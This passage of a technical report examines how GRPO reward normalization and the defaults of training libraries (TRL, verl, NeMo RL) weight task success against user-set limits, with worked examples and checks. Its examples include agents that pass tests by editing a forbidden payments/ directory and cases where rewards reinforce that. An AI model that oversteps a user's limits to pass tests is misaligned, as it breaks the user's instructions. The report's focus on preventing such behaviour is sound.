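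Li and Shi penalize an agent for breaking rules that don't affect whether the task succeeds, such as a rule to check a precondition before acting. They normalize the outcome reward and the penalties separately so that the outcome doesn't outweigh the rarer penalties, and they apply each penalty only to the tokens of the offending action. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the penalties reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Task success was 12.2% without the penalties and 9.7% with them, a difference well within the variation between seeds. With the penalties, the agent took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not become passive.

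It is unclear how much the separate normalization contributed. The full method also rewards compliant actions, starts from a few demonstrations and phases out the penalties, and the main ablation tests those components rather than the normalization. Separate normalization keeps the penalty signal from being diluted in groups that contain a violation, but it cannot create a penalty signal in groups without a violation.

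Another way to protect what the user wanted left alone is to fix the exchange rate inside a single score. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *AiXapply*, trained a model to merge a suggested edit into a file while leaving the rest untouched. An imperfect merge gets

$$r=\max(0,\;1-0.25\,p-0.35\,q)$$

where $p$ counts wrong lines inside the requested edit and $q$ counts changed lines outside it. One stray change costs as much as 1.4 mistakes in the edit itself. GRPO normalizes only the finished score, so this ratio holds in every group until the reward reaches zero. Three stray lines already bring it there, and after that a fourth or a hundredth makes no difference. The trained model merged 93.8% of files correctly. That figure requires both a correct edit and an untouched remainder, so it doesn't show how the two trade off.

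### The missing comparison

None of these experiments changes only the normalization and measures both task success and adherence to the user's instructions. Ichihara and colleagues vary the normalization but measure general quality and length. Liu and colleagues vary it with rewards for correctness, format and length, and Joarder and colleagues with rewards for answer agreement and confidence. The studies of user preferences and authorization measure both task success and adherence, but they change which rewards the agent receives.

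*MDP-GRPO* (2026) trains models with two and three billion parameters to follow requests with several explicit constraints, and finds that ordinary group-relative advantages work poorly when rewards vary little or all responses score alike. Its modified method improved adherence to the constraints, most of all on complex requests. But the method changes the sampling temperatures, the baselines and the shape of the advantage together, and its reward has no task-success term that competes with following the constraints.

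Shen's tasks would suit a direct test, because they measure work and violations separately and come in versions with and without a conflict. One pair of runs could use the binary penalty, and a second pair could use a judge whose scores fall in a narrow range. Each pair would compare joint with per-term normalization, keeping the size of the updates equal. The formulas predict that per-term normalization will produce fewer violations than joint normalization with the narrow judge, as long as the judge's scores reflect the limits, and more violations with the binary penalty wherever the penalty varies more than the task reward.

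## What do training libraries and published recipes do by default, and how can their effect be checked?

Developers who train a model with GRPO usually get the normalization code from a training library, whose default settings determine how much influence each reward term has. Three open-source examples are TRL, from Hugging Face; verl, whose code carries a ByteDance copyright; and NeMo RL, from NVIDIA. All three normalize the summed reward in ordinary GRPO and also offer GDPO, which normalizes each term separately. The settings described below come from Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the verl source code and NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*.

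| | TRL | verl | NeMo RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Development version, June 2026 (stable release v1.6.0) | Source code, July 2026 | Development version, August 2026 |
| Ordinary GRPO | Adds the weighted rewards, then normalizes | Normalizes one total from the developer's scoring code | Normalizes the total reward |
| Default weights | 1 for each reward | 1 each under GDPO | 1 each under GDPO |
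| Per-term option | `multi_objective_aggregation="normalize_then_sum"` | `gdpo`, with the terms listed in `gdpo_reward_keys` | `adv_estimator.name: gdpo` |
| Division by the spread | Group by default, batch or none as options | Group by default, none as an option | Depends on `normalize_rewards` |

These settings can change quickly. By late August 2026, the stable release of TRL was v1.10.0, according to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists papers and the TRL settings that match them.

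In TRL, the choice between group and batch division also changes the relative weight of the reward terms. In the earlier batch of 100 prompts, dividing by each group's spread gave the judge an average coefficient of 0.64 and the tests 0.40. With a single divisor for the whole batch, the tests' coefficient would be four times the judge's, the same ratio as with no division. Hugging Face says batch division makes reward shaping more robust, but in this example it also gives the tests more weight relative to the judge than group division does.

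Selecting GDPO in a configuration file doesn't guarantee that the library divides each reward term by its own spread. Turning off `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` in verl or setting `normalize_rewards` to false in NeMo RL removes that division. Both libraries then add the centred raw terms and normalize the sum over the batch. Within a group, this mixes the terms in the same proportions as joint normalization.

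### Settings that change priorities without an error message

NeMo RL assigns GDPO weights to reward terms in alphabetical order. Suppose the web-shop developer writes the weights for `tests`, `judge` and `penalty` as `[1, 1, 0.5]`, in that order. NeMo RL applies them to `judge`, `penalty` and `tests`, so the tests get half their intended weight and the penalty gets double. For the four attempts in the earlier example, this changes the per-term advantages before the batch step as follows.

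| Attempt | Intended weights | Weights in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| A: fixes the bug, edits `payments/` | +0.02 | −1.35 |
| B: fixes the bug, leaves `payments/` alone | +1.64 | +1.42 |
| C: keeps to every limit, does not fix the bug | +0.56 | +1.35 |
| D: does not fix the bug, a large and messy change | −2.21 | −1.42 |

Attempt C, which leaves the bug in place, now gets almost the same advantage as B, which does everything the user asked. NeMo RL stops if the number of weights is wrong, but it can't detect weights listed in the wrong order.

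Reward scaling can cause the opposite error. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* reference gives 0 to 1 as the default source range. If the developer turns on scaling without changing that range, NeMo RL raises values below 0 to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1. A penalty of −1 for editing `payments/` becomes 0, the same as no violation. The library also clamps the total reward, so the totals of 1.1 for A and 1.7 for B both become 1. Joint normalization then gives both +0.69, so the agent learns nothing from the difference between them.

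NeMo RL can also clip advantages after normalization, although it doesn't by default. NVIDIA gives −5 and 5 as example bounds. These don't affect joint advantages in groups of 16, which can't exceed about 3.9 in size. But in a group of 64 where a single attempt breaks a limit and nothing else varies, that attempt's advantage would be about −7.9. The bounds would reduce this penalty by more than a third, to −5.

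Two other NeMo RL penalties bypass the reward weights. For an invalid tool call or malformed reasoning block, a developer can specify a negative advantage, which replaces the calculated advantage for that message. A value of −1 remains −1 however many responses in the group contain the violation. It applies even when every response makes the same mistake, whereas ordinary group normalization would then give no penalty. The rest of the response keeps its calculated advantage. These options cover only those two errors, but the same approach could apply to forbidden actions if a program can identify the message that contains them.

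### Missing scores

In TRL, a reward function can return no score when it doesn't apply, and the library then leaves that term out of the response's total. This is useful for mixed datasets, since a mathematics checker can't score a programming task. But if a score is missing for only one response in a group, leaving it out has the same effect as a score of zero.

Suppose the judge fails to respond for attempt B and the missing score is counted as zero. B's total falls from 1.7 to 1.0, while A's remains 1.1. Joint normalization now gives A +0.88 and B +0.56, so A, which edited `payments/`, is reinforced most strongly. Counting a missing penalty as zero has the opposite effect, raising the total of an attempt that broke a rule, because zero means that no rule was broken. The developer can avoid both problems by repeating the failed check or excluding the attempt from training.

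A mismatched label causes a related problem in an example from Hugging Face's documentation. The dataset labels its programming prompts `code`, but the programming reward function looks for `coding`, so it returns no score for any prompt. The mathematics function skips the programming prompts as intended, which leaves them with no score. TRL 0.18.0, whose code appears on Liu and colleagues' project page for GDPO, skips missing values when it sums the rewards. Every response to a programming prompt would then total zero, so those prompts would not contribute to training.

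verl stops with an error if a reward term listed for GDPO is absent from the data. Its GDPO function has no step for replacing a single missing score, so the developer's scoring code has to supply a number for every response.

### Groups with no variation

Ordinary GRPO in verl gives every response in a group an advantage of zero when their total rewards are identical. Otherwise it divides by the group's standard deviation plus a constant of 0.000001, which is so small that it does almost nothing to suppress judge noise. A group whose totals have a standard deviation of 0.0001 still gets advantages at 99% of full size.

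GDPO in verl can give non-zero advantages to groups in which no reward varies. Its final batch step averages over tokens, so a long response counts more than a short one. Before this step, the average advantage per response is zero, but the average per token may not be. For example, suppose a batch contains these four responses from two groups.

| Response | Tokens | Before the batch step | After the batch step |
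|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, short | 100 | +1 | +1.89 |
| Group 1, long | 300 | −1 | −1.13 |
| Group 2, first | 200 | 0 | +0.38 |
| Group 2, second | 200 | 0 | +0.38 |

The token average is −0.25, and subtracting it raises every advantage. Both responses in the second group become more likely, even if both are wrong or both break the user's limits. A length reward increases the chance of this upward shift, because long responses then tend to have negative advantages. GDPO's formula averages over responses, which would keep the second group's advantages at zero. Averaging over tokens instead might contribute to the unexplained differences between GDPO runs, but no published experiment has tested this.

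NeMo RL offers DAPO's filter, which removes groups whose total rewards don't vary, but TRL doesn't support it. With a composite reward, the filter keeps a group in which every attempt fails the tests if the judge's scores differ even slightly, and it discards a group in which the terms vary but cancel out in the total. The remaining groups therefore may not provide information about the task or the user's limits.

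### What published recipes specify

Recipes differ widely in how much one term can change the total reward compared with another. The next table shows the largest change each term can make, calculated as its range times its nominal weight. Some entries instead give the size of a single bonus, penalty or mistake.

| Recipe | Terms | Ratio in raw reward | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Correct answer and format | 1 to 1 if both checks return 0 or 1 | Joint normalization |
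| GDPO tool calling | Correct call (−3 to 3) and format (0 to 1) | 6 to 1 | Joint or per-term, compared in separate runs |
| PPP agent | Task success, easy questions and user preferences | 20 to 1 for a bonus, 2 to 1 for a burdensome question | Clips the total to 0–1, then joint normalization |
| MemHarness | Success (10) and format (up to 0.1) | 100 to 1 | Joint, assuming GRPO's usual division |
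| AiXapply | Mistakes inside and outside the requested edit | 1 to 1.4 per mistake | One finished score, then GRPO |

Only PPP and AiXapply directly score whether the model respects what the user wanted. In the other three, the second term scores format, so even a perfect balance between the terms wouldn't keep the model within a limit the user set.

The ratios also don't measure each term's influence. Estimating a recipe's effective weights would require the spread of each term within groups at several points in training. This calculation doesn't apply to KAT-Coder, because its PPO training has no group spread to divide by. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses group comparisons but doesn't divide by the group spread, so its weights can't be interpreted in the same way as R1-Zero's.

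A library's version of a published recipe can omit important parts. The TRL example for DeepSeek-R1 includes only the accuracy and format rewards and sets no weights, so each has a weight of 1. Hugging Face intends the example for the reasoning stages, and it omits the language reward and the final stage, in which DeepSeek-AI trained the model on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers.

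The DAPO example in TRL likewise adds a penalty for overlong responses at the default weight of 1 and leaves out DAPO's filtering of groups with no variation. Another TRL example, based on a paper about long reasoning, gives shorter correct answers a higher correctness reward. Because this sets the trade-off between correctness and length inside a single reward function, no weight in the configuration file can change it.

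### Measuring each term in training

A team can check the balance between reward terms in a short pilot run before full training. For each response, the team needs to record the group, every raw score and the final advantage. NVIDIA recommends tracking each reward separately instead of only the total, but NeMo RL doesn't log the separate rewards by default, so the team has to add that logging.

TRL logs the mean and standard deviation of each reward, but a standard deviation computed over different prompts can be misleading. Suppose half the prompts are so easy that every attempt passes the tests, and the other half so hard that every attempt fails. The test results then have a standard deviation of 0.5 over the batch and zero within every group. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 between prompts and only 0.05 within groups, their standard deviation over the batch is about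 0.21. The tests appear more than twice as influential as the judge, but only the judge affects training, because only its scores vary within groups.

The useful measurements are each term's spread within every group and the share of groups in which it varies. TRL logs the share of responses in groups whose total reward does not vary, but the total can vary even when one term is constant. The case for starting with these measurements follows from the formulas, and published work supports tracking the terms separately.

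The next step is to calculate each effective weight, which is $w_k s_k/s_R$ under joint normalization or $w_k$ under per-term normalization before any batch step. Girgis and colleagues have published an example of tracking effective weights during training. The team should calculate them separately for prompts where the tests vary and prompts where they don't, and again for prompts with explicit user limits.

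Under per-term normalization, exchange rates change with the spreads, so they need the same breakdown. For the web shop, the team could report how many judge points make up for a failed test, with examples of changes that differ by that many points.

### Checking what the advantage reinforces

Correlations between terms can reverse a term's effect, so the team should also correlate each raw term with the final advantage within each group, then average these correlations over groups. MO-GRPO's correlation theorem supports this check, which also works for small groups and for advantages that the library has clipped or replaced.

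The correlation from a single group is too noisy to interpret, because in groups of eight the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 0.38. Averaging over 100 groups reduces the standard error to about 0.04, which is usually enough to distinguish a true correlation of 0.1 from zero. If the intent term's average correlation is positive over all prompts but negative on prompts where test results vary, the agent is learning to follow instructions only when that doesn't compete with passing the tests.

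The team can also write pairs of responses and decide which response in each pair the user would prefer before looking at any scores. Editing a real response to make a pair is easier than writing a whole agent session, and it lets the team change one aspect at a time.

| Preferred response | Other response | Likely problem if the reward reverses them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug within the limits | Fixes the bug but edits `payments/` | The judge or penalty misses the violation |
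| Fixes the bug within the limits | Keeps to the limits but leaves the bug | The verifier is wrong |
| Fixes the bug but renames a variable unnecessarily | Keeps to the limits but leaves the bug | The intent term counts too much |
| Keeps to the limits but leaves the bug | Fixes the bug by rewriting payment code | The task-success term counts too much |

Under joint normalization, comparing two responses' weighted totals is enough to tell which one gets the higher advantage. Under per-term normalization, the order can depend on the other responses in the group, so the team should insert each pair into several recorded groups for the same prompt and run the library's own advantage calculation. It should record the signs of the advantages as well as their order, because a preferred response can rank higher and still become less likely if its advantage is negative.

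This test needs no training run and would also catch errors such as weights in the wrong order. It follows from the formulas, but this report cites no published experiment that supports it. Even if the ranking is correct, the trained agent may not behave as intended, because the pairs may be rare in the responses it samples.

### Testing the trained model

The last step is to test the trained model on new tasks and measure task success and respect for the user's limits separately. This step has stronger published support, since the results for Shen's resource tasks and the PPP experiments include both measures. Where possible, the evaluation should use a different judge from the one used in training, so that adaptation to the training judge isn't mistaken for better behaviour.

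Separate averages for finishing tasks and respecting limits don't show how often the agent does both. If it finishes 70% of tasks and respects the limits on 80%, it could do both on anywhere from 50% to 70% of them. The team therefore needs to count the attempts in each of the four combinations of finished or unfinished and obeyed or disobeyed. It also needs many attempts to measure rare violations, since 300 independent attempts without a violation only support the claim that the violation rate is below 1%, at roughly 95% confidence.

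A team has to train matched models to find out whether normalization caused a difference. NVIDIA gives commands for two runs with the same rewards and data, one using GRPO and the other GDPO. It expects low-variance terms to stall under GRPO and each term to improve at its own rate under GDPO. These are predictions rather than results. A term can also stall because it is hard to learn or already near its maximum.

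The GDPO documentation describes `reward_weights` as part of the per-term sum, so if the weights are unequal, the team must make sure the GRPO total uses the same ones. GDPO's batch step also changes the size of the updates. The team could repeat both runs with several random seeds and add a third version, GRPO with weights corrected once for each term's typical spread, to help separate the effect of per-term normalization from a simple change of scale.
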